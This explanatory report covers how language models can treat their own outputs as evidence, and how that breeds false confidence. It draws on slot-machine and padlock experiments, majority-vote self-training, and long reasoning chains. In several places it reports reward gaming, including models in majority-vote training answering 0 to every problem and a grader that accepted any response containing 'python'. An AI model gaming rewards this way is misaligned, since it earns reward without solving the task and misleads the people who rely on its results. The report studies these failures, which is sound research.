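Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from many records of the expert's choices. Each record lists the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand, so every record shows a prize.

The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 50 percent. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there, because the expert's choice depends on where the prize is.

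Now the model takes the expert's place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it follows its own predictions and picks a box at random, say box 1. The pick enters its record where the expert's choice would have been, so the model infers, as before, that the prize is in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have inferred with equal confidence that the prize was in box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

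The mistake can be described with notation from the study of cause and effect. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that someone opens. P(θ | a) is the probability of θ after seeing the expert choose a, and P(θ | do(a)) is the probability of θ when a was chosen without any knowledge of θ. Here P(θ = 1 | a = 1) is 1, while P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) is still 1/2. When the model chooses a box itself, it uses P(θ | a) where it should use P(θ | do(a)), so it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is.

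Once the box is open, there is also an outcome, o. The two ways of updating are then (∝ means "is proportional to"):

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The two formulas differ only in P(a | θ), the probability that an expert would choose a if θ were true. The second formula leaves out this term but keeps the outcome, so a model that opens box 1 and finds a frog can still work out that the prize is in box 2. In general, an agent can learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it chose them. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) assumes the same rule in its proofs.

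The rule depends on what causes what. If a host put the prize in whichever box the player chose, the choice would reveal where the prize was. The mistake also disappears if the model can see where the prize is, because then its choice depends on the location, as the expert's does.

### How a loss can strengthen a false belief

Ortega and colleagues tested whether real outcomes quickly correct the delusion, using a simulated gambler and five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75 percent of the time and each of the others 25 percent. An imperfect expert played the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. A model imitated this expert for 20 rounds without knowing which machine was best.

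When the model treated its own plays as evidence, it chose machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds of one run, although that machine paid out only five times. In another run it mostly played machine 2. Only the third run settled on machine 1, the best one. When the model treated its plays as its own choices, it tried more machines early on, and all three runs ended mostly on machine 1.

Losing didn't help because the false evidence from the model's own choice was stronger than the evidence from the loss. An expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best one, so each play multiplies the odds in favor of that machine over any other by 6. A loss is only a third as likely on the best machine, so the model correctly multiplies the odds by 1/3. Each losing play therefore doubles the odds that the machine is the best, when it should have cut them to a third.

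### Certainty from repetition

The same thing can happen with statements. Suppose a model has no information about whether a claim is true, and that people who made such claims in its training data were right 80 percent of the time. The model writes that the claim is true, then reads this as though an informed person had written it. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. If it repeats the claim and treats each repetition as another informed opinion, its confidence rises quickly:

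| Times asserted | Model's odds | Model's confidence | How often the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 50% |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 50% |

Circular inference in the brain counts a real observation too many times, but this model has made no observation. The table assumes that each assertion is independent. Writers repeat themselves, so a well-trained model should learn that a second assertion in the same document adds little evidence, though the first would still quadruple the odds.

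The model won't always agree with itself, because it picks its words at random according to their probabilities. At 80 percent confidence, the chance that its next assertion agrees is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent. Agreement raises its confidence to 94 percent, and disagreement lowers it back to 50 percent. The weighted average is 0.68 × 94 + 0.32 × 50, which is 80 percent again.

This works for any level of confidence p. The two possible new beliefs, each multiplied by its probability, are 0.8p and 0.2p, which add up to p, so the model's average belief across runs stays the same. In any single run, its belief can't settle between 0 and 1, because another assertion would always shift it. As the model continues, it approaches certainty that the claim is true or certainty that it is false. Since the average stays where it started, the probability of ending up convinced that the claim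 is true equals the prior.

The model is therefore right only as often as a random guess drawn from its prior. With even odds, that is half the time. Suppose instead that it starts out giving each claim a 70 percent chance of being true, and that 70 percent of the claims are true. It will become convinced of 70 percent of them and reject the rest, regardless of which are true, so it will be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 percent, of cases. If it wrote nothing and answered "true" every time, it would be right in 70 percent.

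This error is hard to detect from the model's beliefs alone. Tests for belief entrenchment, such as the Martingale Score, check whether a reasoner's current belief predicts which way that belief will move next. Here it doesn't, so the model would pass. Comparing the model's confidence with the facts would expose the error, since it is 98.5 percent sure of claims that are true half the time. These tests would also detect the error if the model always wrote the more probable assertion instead of choosing at random, because the model would then repeat its first guess forever.

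### The padlock experiment

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which someone asks a language model who wrote a research paper. The model lacks the answer but happens to write "Maxwell", which then becomes part of its context. In the training data, people who named a paper's author usually knew who it was, so the model may continue as though Maxwell's authorship were established.

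One experiment measured this effect with a game in which a player opens a padlock by flipping 15 switches, one at a time, until they match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the last five were random. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network that most language models use, on games played by experts who knew the whole code. The model could learn the first ten digits but not the last five. It could also learn that when an expert flipped one of the last five switches, the new position was correct. When the model itself flipped those switches, it therefore predicted that the lock would open.

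The delusion measure compares the model's probability that the lock will open with the true probability. It is zero when the two match and about 1.39 when a model is certain of something that has a one in four chance of happening. The model scored 1.3863 after learning from the experts.

Douglas and colleagues then let the model play, labeled each game by whether the lock had actually opened, and trained the model further on those games. The score fell to 0.1773, about an eighth of its previous value. The model opened the lock only slightly more often, in 17.1 percent of games instead of 16.3 percent, but its estimate of its chances became much more realistic. A model trained on random play, with no expert games, succeeded 0.05 percent of the time.

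The further training worked because the model's own flips of the last five switches had no connection to the code, so its games showed what happens when someone flips those switches without knowing the code. The training also needed the labels. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining will confirm a model's delusions if its writing goes back into its training data with nothing to show which statements were true. The padlock model was also tiny, and Douglas and colleagues left full-scale language models for later work.

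Another remedy, which Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, keeps an expert present during training. The model makes its own choice, the expert then reveals what they would have done, and the training penalizes the model if it gave the expert's choice a low probability. The expert has to know the hidden fact and respond to whatever situation the model has created. Recordings of what experts did aren't enough, and most text on the internet is this kind of recording.

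### Could a language model be solipsistic?

Solipsism is the view that only one's own mind exists. In *Scrutinizing the foundations*, the philosopher Andreea Esanu argues that self-delusion could make language models solipsistic in a weak sense. Esanu imagines an agent that imitates people who call the fire department. People call when there is a fire, but the agent has learned only from the calls and their results. It makes a call, infers from the call that there is a fire, and calls again, and nothing in its own reasoning can show it that there is no fire.

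The argument draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about rules. Wittgenstein held that thinking one is following a rule is different from following it, because otherwise nothing could count as a mistake. Other people must be able to say that someone has gone wrong, so Esanu accepts that a truly private language is impossible and doesn't claim that models have one. Esanu makes the weaker claim that a model's text may move steadily away from human language and from the world while keeping some of its original coherence, and expects each round of retraining to make this worse. Training on human feedback, in which people's ratings guide the model towards better responses, would reduce the problem without removing its cause.

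Esanu's weak solipsism is close to what this report calls drift. But the padlock experiment contradicts the prediction that retraining always makes it worse, at least when the new data include real outcomes. Esanu was writing about models such as GPT-3.5, which mostly produced text. An agent that runs a program and reads an error message gets outside evidence that can show it is wrong, although the slot machine example shows that it may not give that evidence enough weight. Esanu also suggests that transformers may be unable to learn to distinguish their own words from evidence, and that recurrent networks, an older design, might do better. Ortega and colleagues' work doesn't support this, since they describe counterfactual teaching for both kinds of network.

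### How much models trust what they have written

The theory predicts that a model will become more confident when it sees its own answer, even though the answer adds no new information. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. The models then gave a final answer, sometimes after advice from a fictional second model. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it.

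Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent of the time when it was visible. With no advice and a visible answer, it never changed its answer, and its confidence averaged 21 percentage points above the level given by Bayes' rule. With the answer hidden, that gap was close to zero. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep their answers when those were visible.

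The theory predicts this result, but there is another possible explanation. People seldom contradict themselves from one line to the next, so Gemma may have learned that whoever says "b" will say "b" again. The researchers measured its confidence from the probability of the next token, which can't distinguish a habit of repeating an answer from a changed belief about the city. Gemma did respond to advice when its own answer was hidden. If the adviser disagreed, its confidence then moved about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes.

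Gemma relied less on its apparent earlier answer when it could easily check that answer. In another test, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time. Ortega and colleagues would expect this, since they think self-delusion matters little when the available observations settle the question.

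However, the model has to be able to use those observations. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze with the whole map in its context. Partway through the model's reasoning, they added a sentence saying, without giving a reason, that its second-choice move was correct. When the model had put less than 70 percent probability on its first choice, the added sentence changed its preferred move every time. When it had put 95 percent or more on its first choice, the sentence still changed its preference in 62.5 percent of cases. A neutral sentence had this effect 9.6 percent of the time. Because the researchers wrote the sentences, the result shows how much influence a bare assertion can have, but not how often a model produces one that misleads it.

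### The brain's copy of its own commands

To discount its own words, a model would need to identify them. Ortega and colleagues point out that the brain has a mechanism for this. When it sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a signal to the areas that process sensation, which prepares them for the result. This may be why people can't tickle themselves. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) explains how researchers study this signal in speech. They record participants' brain activity while the participants repeatedly say "ah", and again while they listen to a recording of themselves. The hearing areas respond less during speaking than during listening. If the researchers distort the sound as the person speaks, the response is no longer reduced, so the signal seems to include a prediction of what the voice should sound like.

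More than a dozen studies have found that this reduction is smaller in people with schizophrenia and in young people at high risk of it. Some psychotic symptoms look like a failure to recognize one's own actions. *Neural responses to feedback information produced by self-generated or other-generated decision-making* gives the examples of feeling that an outside force controls one's movements or puts thoughts into one's mind.

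Inner speech is the closest comparison to a chain of thought. Whitford, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech*, asked people to imagine saying "ba" or "bi" at the exact moment they heard one of these syllables. In 43 healthy people, the brain's early response to the sound was smaller when the imagined and real syllables matched. In 55 patients who were hearing voices, it was larger when they matched. The researchers had expected 44 patients who weren't hearing voices to resemble the healthy group, but these patients' response was smaller when the syllables didn't match.

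It is less clear whether a weaker signal goes with worse symptoms. In *Corollary discharge dysfunction in auditory verbal hallucinations*, Sonnelid, Boden and colleagues (2026) found this link among 14 patients who heard voices. But earlier studies had disagreed, and the difference between these patients and 15 healthy people was not statistically significant. The mechanism also doesn't fail completely in schizophrenia. According to *Implicit Timing as the Missing Link between Neurobiological and Self Disorders*, patients still dampen sensations they cause themselves, but less than other people do.

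A model that has only learned to predict text has no such mechanism, but later training may provide part of one. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a response by Anthropic's Claude and then asked the model about it. Claude said that the word was an accident. When Lindsey repeated the test after adding a pattern associated with bread to the model's internal activity from before the response, Claude said that it had meant to write the word. It was apparently comparing the word with what it had been about to say, much as the brain compares a sound with the one it expected. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this most clearly, but Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable.

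The rule also requires more than recognizing a sentence as one's own. A person who remembers making a guess may still come to rely on it. Gemma likewise became more confident even though the earlier answer was visibly its own.

### Which written steps the argument applies to

A model can benefit from its own writing because many steps in a chain of thought don't guess at anything hidden. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper might write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them to get 408. Each line follows from the question, and writing it down makes the next line easier. The maze experiment suggests that models benefit in a similar way. Okcu and colleagues estimated what gpt-oss-20b believed about its position and which moves it preferred, and calculated how far its chosen move fell short of the best one given those beliefs. Reasoning reduced the shortfall from 0.467 to 0.268, although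 the estimates of its position became less precise. The model seems to have made better use of the information it had without learning more about where it was.

The same problem can arise in mathematics. If the model writes "17 × 24 = 418" without doing the multiplication, it is imitating people who did, but its result is a guess, like "Maxwell", whereas theirs would have been good evidence. The argument applies to steps the model had no grounds for when it wrote them. These include unsupported claims about facts, other people's intentions or the model's surroundings, and results it states without working them out. The argument also applies to choices, since deciding to search a particular file is no evidence that the answer is there. It doesn't apply to a correct deduction from the context or to a tool's output, although restating that output adds no further evidence. A faulty deduction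 can also mislead later steps, but that is an ordinary reasoning mistake.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own writing instead of imitating better-informed people. Developers have reasoning models write their own chains of thought and reward those that lead to good results. Like the padlock model's further training, this pairs the model's own writing with real outcomes, so the model can learn how far to trust its guesses. Douglas and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may help for the same reason, but they didn't test this. A rater who can't check a claim may also reward one that only sounds right.

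Training is likely to correct a false statement most strongly when the statement leads to a wrong answer and the model loses reward. In Kaufman's conversations, Gemini called the search results simulated and still gave the right answers. If its training rewarded only the answers, it would have done little to teach Gemini that such a statement was a guess.

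## Does agreement among a model's own answers show that they are true?

When a model repeats a claim within one chain of thought, the repetition adds no evidence. Agreement among separate attempts looks more promising. A model can answer a question ten times, each time in a fresh context where it can't read its other answers. If all ten answers match, that seems like a reason to trust the answer, just as a detective trusts a story that several witnesses tell separately. Philosophers have worked out when the detective's trust is justified.

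### When witnesses who agree are probably right

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that unreliable witnesses can together establish a story. A false witness could tell any of a great many stories, so several of them would be very unlikely to tell the same one by chance. Suppose ten people could have committed a theft. Each witness has a 20 percent chance of having seen the thief, and otherwise names one of the ten at random. If one witness names John, the probability that he did it is 28 percent. It rises to 58 percent if two witnesses name him, and to 83 percent if three do.

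This depends on two conditions. First, each report must be evidence for the claim on its own. If none of the witnesses saw the thief, the probability that John did it stays at 10 percent however many of them name him. Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson proved that if neither of two independent reports changes the probability of a claim by itself, the two together don't change it either. This contradicts a view BonJour once held, that independent witnesses who agree need no initial credibility.

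Second, the reports must be independent given the facts. If A is the claim and E₁ and E₂ are the two reports, this means:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A)

Once we know whether John did it, the first witness's report should not help us predict the second's. This condition fails if the second witness overheard the first, or if both saw the same misleading photograph, even if they have never met.

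### Why more coherent reports can be less probable

Philosophers have tried to define a measure of coherence by which a more coherent set of witness reports is more likely to be true, if everything else is equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no such measure exists, even when the witnesses are credible and independent. Olsson proved a similar result in 2005.

Suppose three of the ten suspects in the theft are cooks. In one version of the case, two witnesses name John. In the other, they report only the thief's job, and both say "cook."

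| Chance that each witness saw the thief | Probability of John's guilt if both name him | Probability of a cook's guilt if both say "a cook" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 45% |
| 50% | 93% | 89% |

Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence gives the agreement on John a score of 10 and the agreement on a cook 3.3, because agreement on something specific is more striking. But if the witnesses are unreliable, the reports about John are less likely to be true than the reports about a cook. A measure that ranked the cook higher would be wrong when the witnesses are reliable, because the reports about John are then more likely to be true. Olsson proved that this problem affects every measure that doesn't give all cases of two agreeing witnesses the same score. Bovens and Hartmann compared two sets of three claims and found that which set is more probable depends on how reliable the witnesses are.

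Some philosophers accept these results and look for a weaker connection between coherence and truth. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, higher coherence usually went with higher probability for almost all the established measures. Others dispute the assumptions behind the results. Huemer rejects the standard definition of independence, and several authors want to hold more conditions equal when comparing two sets of reports. Olsson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coherentism, replies that if enough conditions are held equal, coherence will track truth by definition. He agrees that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs.

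The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an argument that adding an explanation can make a set of claims more coherent without making it more probable. Suppose one person reports that Tweety is a bird, and another that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly until someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims are more coherent than the first two, but they can't be more probable, because the added claim could also be false. Bovens and Olsson pointed out that this ignores the source of the third claim. If a third witness reported that Tweety is a penguin, that report is evidence too, and the three claims may be more probable given all three reports than the first two claims were given only two.

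That reply doesn't help someone who invents the penguin to reconcile the other two claims. Gemini's idea that a tester had simulated the news from 2026 was this kind of invention, since no source had reported a simulation.

### Ten answers from one model

In 2022 Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, a method in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common final answer is selected. This answer is right more often than a single attempt, because random mistakes tend to produce different wrong answers.

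Fresh contexts prevent the attempts from influencing one another, but they all still come from the same model and the same question. Wording that misleads the model once may mislead it every time. The attempts are then not independent given the facts, like the witnesses who saw the same photograph.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question. There is a 30 percent chance that it misreads the question, in which case every attempt gives the same wrong answer. Otherwise each attempt is independently right 90 percent of the time. A single attempt is therefore right in 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent, of cases. Someone who knew only that figure, and assumed that the attempts were independent, would become far too confident when they agreed:

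| Attempts, all in agreement | Confidence if attempts were independent | How often the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 74% | 65% |
| 5 | 93% | 58% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 45% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 22% |

A model that has understood the question gives ten correct answers in a row only 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), while a misreading produces the same wrong answer every time. Since the model understands the question with probability 0.7, the chance of ten correct answers is 0.7 × 0.35, or about 24 percent. The chance of ten identical wrong answers is 30 percent, so unanimous answers are right only about 45 percent of the time. A vote of nine to one would be much more reassuring because it could not happen if the model had misread the question, so the nine are almost certainly right.

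Voting still helps in this example. The majority of ten attempts is right almost 70 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for one attempt. But more attempts can't raise accuracy above 70 percent, because they show only which answer the model gives most often, and that answer is wrong whenever the model misreads the question.

A model's most common answer to a difficult problem is often wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, sampled 64 answers from the small open model Qwen3-4B-Base for each of 134 difficult math problems. The majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. Asking several different models may not help much, because they can share errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

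### Rewarding the majority answer

In reinforcement learning, developers usually reward a reasoning model when its answer matches a known solution or passes an automatic test. For many problems, no solution is available, so researchers have tried using the model's own majority answer instead. The model answers each question several times. Attempts that match the most common answer earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely, and the process repeats with new answers.

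This works surprisingly well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of math problems, using 32 answers to each problem, and tested it on separate competition problems. Early in training, the model improved about as fast as one that learned from the correct answers, and its peak accuracy was roughly twice its accuracy before training.

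On the hardest set, which had about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The reward jumped at the same time, so the model's answers agreed with each other more often even as fewer of them were correct. After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. *From the Inside Out* (2026) also reports that agreement rises much faster when a model trains on majority votes than when it trains on correct answers.

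### Why the initial favorite wins

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved that training on the majority vote drives a model towards whichever answer it favored at the start. If training ran to completion on a single vote, the odds that the model gives the majority answer would change as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

The number β sets how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from its previous version. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with e^(1/β) in place of the likelihood ratio, although the vote contains no new information about the problem. If e^(1/β) is 4, an answer that starts with a probability of 40 percent rises to 73 percent, then 91 percent, then 98 percent. A real update moves the probability in the same direction, but not as far. The proof shows that if the majority answer never changes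 and every update makes it more probable, the model ends up giving that answer every time, whether or not it is right.

In the prize-or-frog problem, by contrast, the model could become certain of either box, because it chose at random instead of by majority.

He and colleagues saw a similar effect when they rewarded a small model for confidence in its answers instead of for agreement. They trained it separately on each of 25 problems. On 22 of them, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred. On the other three, training corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. They also compared several rewards based on confidence, and each went wrong in its own way. One led to very short responses, because longer text has a lower total probability. Two others led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict.

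However, the proof doesn't explain why accuracy collapses. If the model settled on its initial favorite answer for every problem, its accuracy would level off near that of the original majority vote, which is usually better than a single attempt. Accuracy can fall well below that level only if the favorites change, which contradicts the first assumption. Shafayat and colleagues explain why the favorites might change. The reward depends only on agreement, so a model can earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every problem, and on hard problems this may be easier to learn than the mathematics.

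### Correct reasoning, then zero

A model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority of the model's own attempts. After 846 training steps, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. On another problem, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because the other attempts had also ended in 0, even though the final answers no longer had anything to do with the reasoning before them.

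Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting gave lasting improvements only to models with extra training in mathematics. Llama, a model family that did badly, produced more varied responses than the Qwen models that did well, so a lack of variety doesn't explain its failure. Llama's problem on math was that its written steps often didn't support its final answer, as judged by another model. After the researchers trained a small Llama model on worked examples with explicit reasoning, it did learn from majority votes.

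Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had already warned that a model rewarded by majority vote could earn that reward by answering "0" to every math problem. They proposed a reward that also considers the intermediate steps. At each step, they measured the probability the model gave to each final answer its attempts had produced. The model usually favored its eventual answer early in correct attempts and wavered for longer in wrong ones. A small Llama model trained with a reward based on this pattern, plus a bonus for exploring, scored 51.2 percent on a math benchmark, compared with 51.8 percent for training on correct answers. The method should penalize a 0 that doesn't follow from the earlier steps, but a model that misread the question and then reasoned steadily from its misreading could still be rewarded.

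Collapse also depends on the amount of training data. When He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on sets of different sizes, sets of 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse, while sets of 512 or more did. On the smaller sets, the model soon agrees with itself on every problem, which leaves little to reward. In one test, the majority answer was wrong on almost all of 32 problems, yet training on them still improved the model's results on other problems.

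Shafayat and colleagues prevented collapse by taking all the votes from the original model before training, so the model couldn't earn more reward by changing the majority answer. They could also stop training at the right time by checking accuracy on a few problems with known answers, but those answers have to come from outside the model.

### What exploration can and cannot do

Another common remedy is to encourage exploration, for example with a bonus for rare answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how strong the encouragement has to be. They modeled training on one problem with n possible answers, where the reward for an answer is the probability that another attempt would agree with it. Exploration pulls the model towards giving every answer equally often, with strength c.

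If c is below 1/n, the model commits to one answer. If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), it always returns to an even spread. Between these values, the outcome depends on where the model starts. With ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.1 and about 0.28. Suppose c is 0.2 and one answer is ahead while the other nine are equally probable. The model returns to an even spread if the leading answer starts at 20 percent, but if that answer starts at 30 percent, it settles at about 76 percent. Exploration is therefore most effective early in training, before one answer has a large lead.

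But exploration can't correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang proved that exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their ranking, so an answer that starts in second place stays there. It can only keep the correct answer from disappearing, which is useful if there is another way to identify that answer. They tested a bonus for rare answers on a math benchmark. The correct answer was more likely to appear at least once in 32 attempts, but a single attempt was less likely to be right than after ordinary training on majority votes.

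### How wrong votes can still teach the right lesson

Wilson and colleagues found that training a model on its own majority votes can teach it correct answers it didn't already favor. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way for 20 steps, then retested it on the difficult problems, almost none of which were in its training data. Of the 66 problems whose majority answer had been wrong, 13 now had a correct one, about three times as many as new random samples would change by chance.

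Their explanation is that every update combines the results of many problems and changes parameters that all of them share, so a model doesn't learn each problem separately. In a batch of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own result accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's response to that problem. The first training batch contained 76 problems with a wrong majority answer, and its update still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of them.

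Wilson and colleagues tested this by scoring the same responses twice, once against majority votes and once against the correct answers, and comparing the updates that would result. An update is a small change to all of a model's parameters, and the cosine between two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For Qwen3-4B-Base, two updates from correct answers to different problems had a cosine of 0.606, because much of each update is specific to its own problems. The cosine between a majority-vote update and a correct-answer update was almost the same, at 0.600. After correcting for this variation between problems, they estimated that the cosine between majority-vote and correct-answer updates was within about 0.01 of 1 for all five models tested.

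The reason lies in how errors add up. If B contributions have a typical length s and an average cosine ρ between pairs, the length L of their sum is given by:

L² = B × s² × (1 + (B − 1) × ρ)

Contributions from correct answers point slightly in the same direction, with ρ at about 0.02. In a batch of 256 problems, their sum is about 40 times as long as a single contribution. The errors from wrong votes have almost nothing in common, so their ρ is close to zero, and 76 errors, each as long as a single contribution, add up to only about 9 times that length. As the batch grows, the shared signal grows faster than the errors, so the errors matter less.

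The effect of the errors therefore depends on whether they resemble one another. When Wilson and colleagues marked 20 percent of responses wrongly at random, the update still pointed in the right direction. They then marked the same share wrongly by a rule that favored short wrong responses over long correct ones, and the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one fell to 0.29. With 31 percent marked wrongly, the cosine was slightly negative, which means the update pointed away from the correct one.

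Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion from the studies in their survey. In one, a model scored 72 percent on a math benchmark even when the rewards for 40 percent of questions were reversed, compared with 76 percent when they were all correct. In another, the scoring program wrongly accepted any response that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6 percent to 0.6 percent. Unlike a random error, this is one a model can learn to trigger. Random errors can still do harm, and one Llama model collapsed when only 30 percent of the rewards were reversed.

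### Errors that many questions share

These findings are compatible with the misreading example, in which all the attempts at one question share an error, so a vote among them can't correct it. But if the model misreads different questions in different ways, the errors largely cancel out during training, and what the model learns from the other questions may correct the original misreading.

These results are also compatible with collapse. Wilson and colleagues trained for only about 20 steps, whereas Shafayat and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues observed collapse after hundreds of steps. Once a model begins to answer 0 to many unrelated problems, the wrong votes all reward that behavior, so their errors should add up instead of canceling.

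Even in the short runs, training on correct answers worked better than training on majority votes. Before training, the majority answer from 64 attempts by Qwen3-4B-Base was right on 74.7 percent of 500 math problems. After 20 steps, this rose to 77.2 percent with training on majority votes and 84.5 percent with training on correct answers. Training on majority votes raised the accuracy of single attempts much more, by about 24 percentage points, so most of its benefit came from making one attempt as accurate as a vote. Wilson and colleagues can't fully explain the gap between the two kinds of training. They found that the errors from successive updates were slightly alike, so they built up a little faster than unrelated errors would. They also found that the model improved much less when trained on votes from the original model than on votes from the current one, although Shafayat and colleagues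 had obtained comparable results with both.

Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail where a model has the same misconception about many questions. Gemini's doubt about the date seems to be such a misconception, because a false assumption about the year can affect any question about recent events. If Gemini were trained on its own majority answers to questions about whether such events were real, the wrong answers would probably all reflect the same assumption, and training would strengthen it.

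## Do longer chains of reasoning drift further from the facts?

Training a model on its own answers can strengthen a misconception over hundreds of updates. Mistakes can spread faster within a single chain of thought, because later steps build on earlier ones. If every step has a 99 percent chance of being right, a chain of 100 steps has only about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no mistakes. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made this kind of argument in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed." An autoregressive model produces each token from the tokens before it.

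Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out what the argument assumes. Every step must have the same accuracy, whatever happened on the other steps, and the model must never correct a mistake. The number of steps H that it can then complete with success rate s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 percent, it has an even chance of completing 693. So the argument that makes long chains look hopeless also implies that a small gain in per-step accuracy can make them ten times longer.

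Allowing for corrections changes the result even more. Suppose each step has a 1 percent chance of leading correct reasoning astray and a 20 percent chance of correcting reasoning that has gone astray. As the chain grows, the chance that the reasoning is on track settles at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01), or about 95 percent. If the chance of a correction is also 1 percent, that figure falls to 50 percent. Whether long chains drift therefore depends on how often models make mistakes and how often they correct them.

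### How long a task models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models' time horizon had been doubling about every seven months. In May 2026, METR added a note to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were still improving fast and getting harder to measure.

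Suppose a model has a time horizon of 16 hours. If a person takes one step a minute, a task of that length has 960 steps, and a model that never corrected itself would need to get each step right 99.93 percent of the time to have an even chance of finishing. This comparison is rough because, as METR explains, a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and agents often need fewer actions than people do. Still, agents seem much more likely to make mistakes and fix them than to be that accurate at every step, since they can run their code and see what happens.

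METR's data also suggest that failures aren't independent slips. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, apparently because it had the skills for some tasks and lacked them for others. METR usually runs each task six times, and if every run had an even chance of success, only 1.6 percent of tasks would produce six successes.

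Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from steady compounding, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty increased with length.

The exact horizons are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

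### When one mistake leads to more

In 2023, Muru Zhang and colleagues described hallucination snowballing, in which a model that has given a wrong answer makes further false claims to support it. Sinha and colleagues measured a related effect on a task that required no argument. They gave models a list pairing common words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the result.

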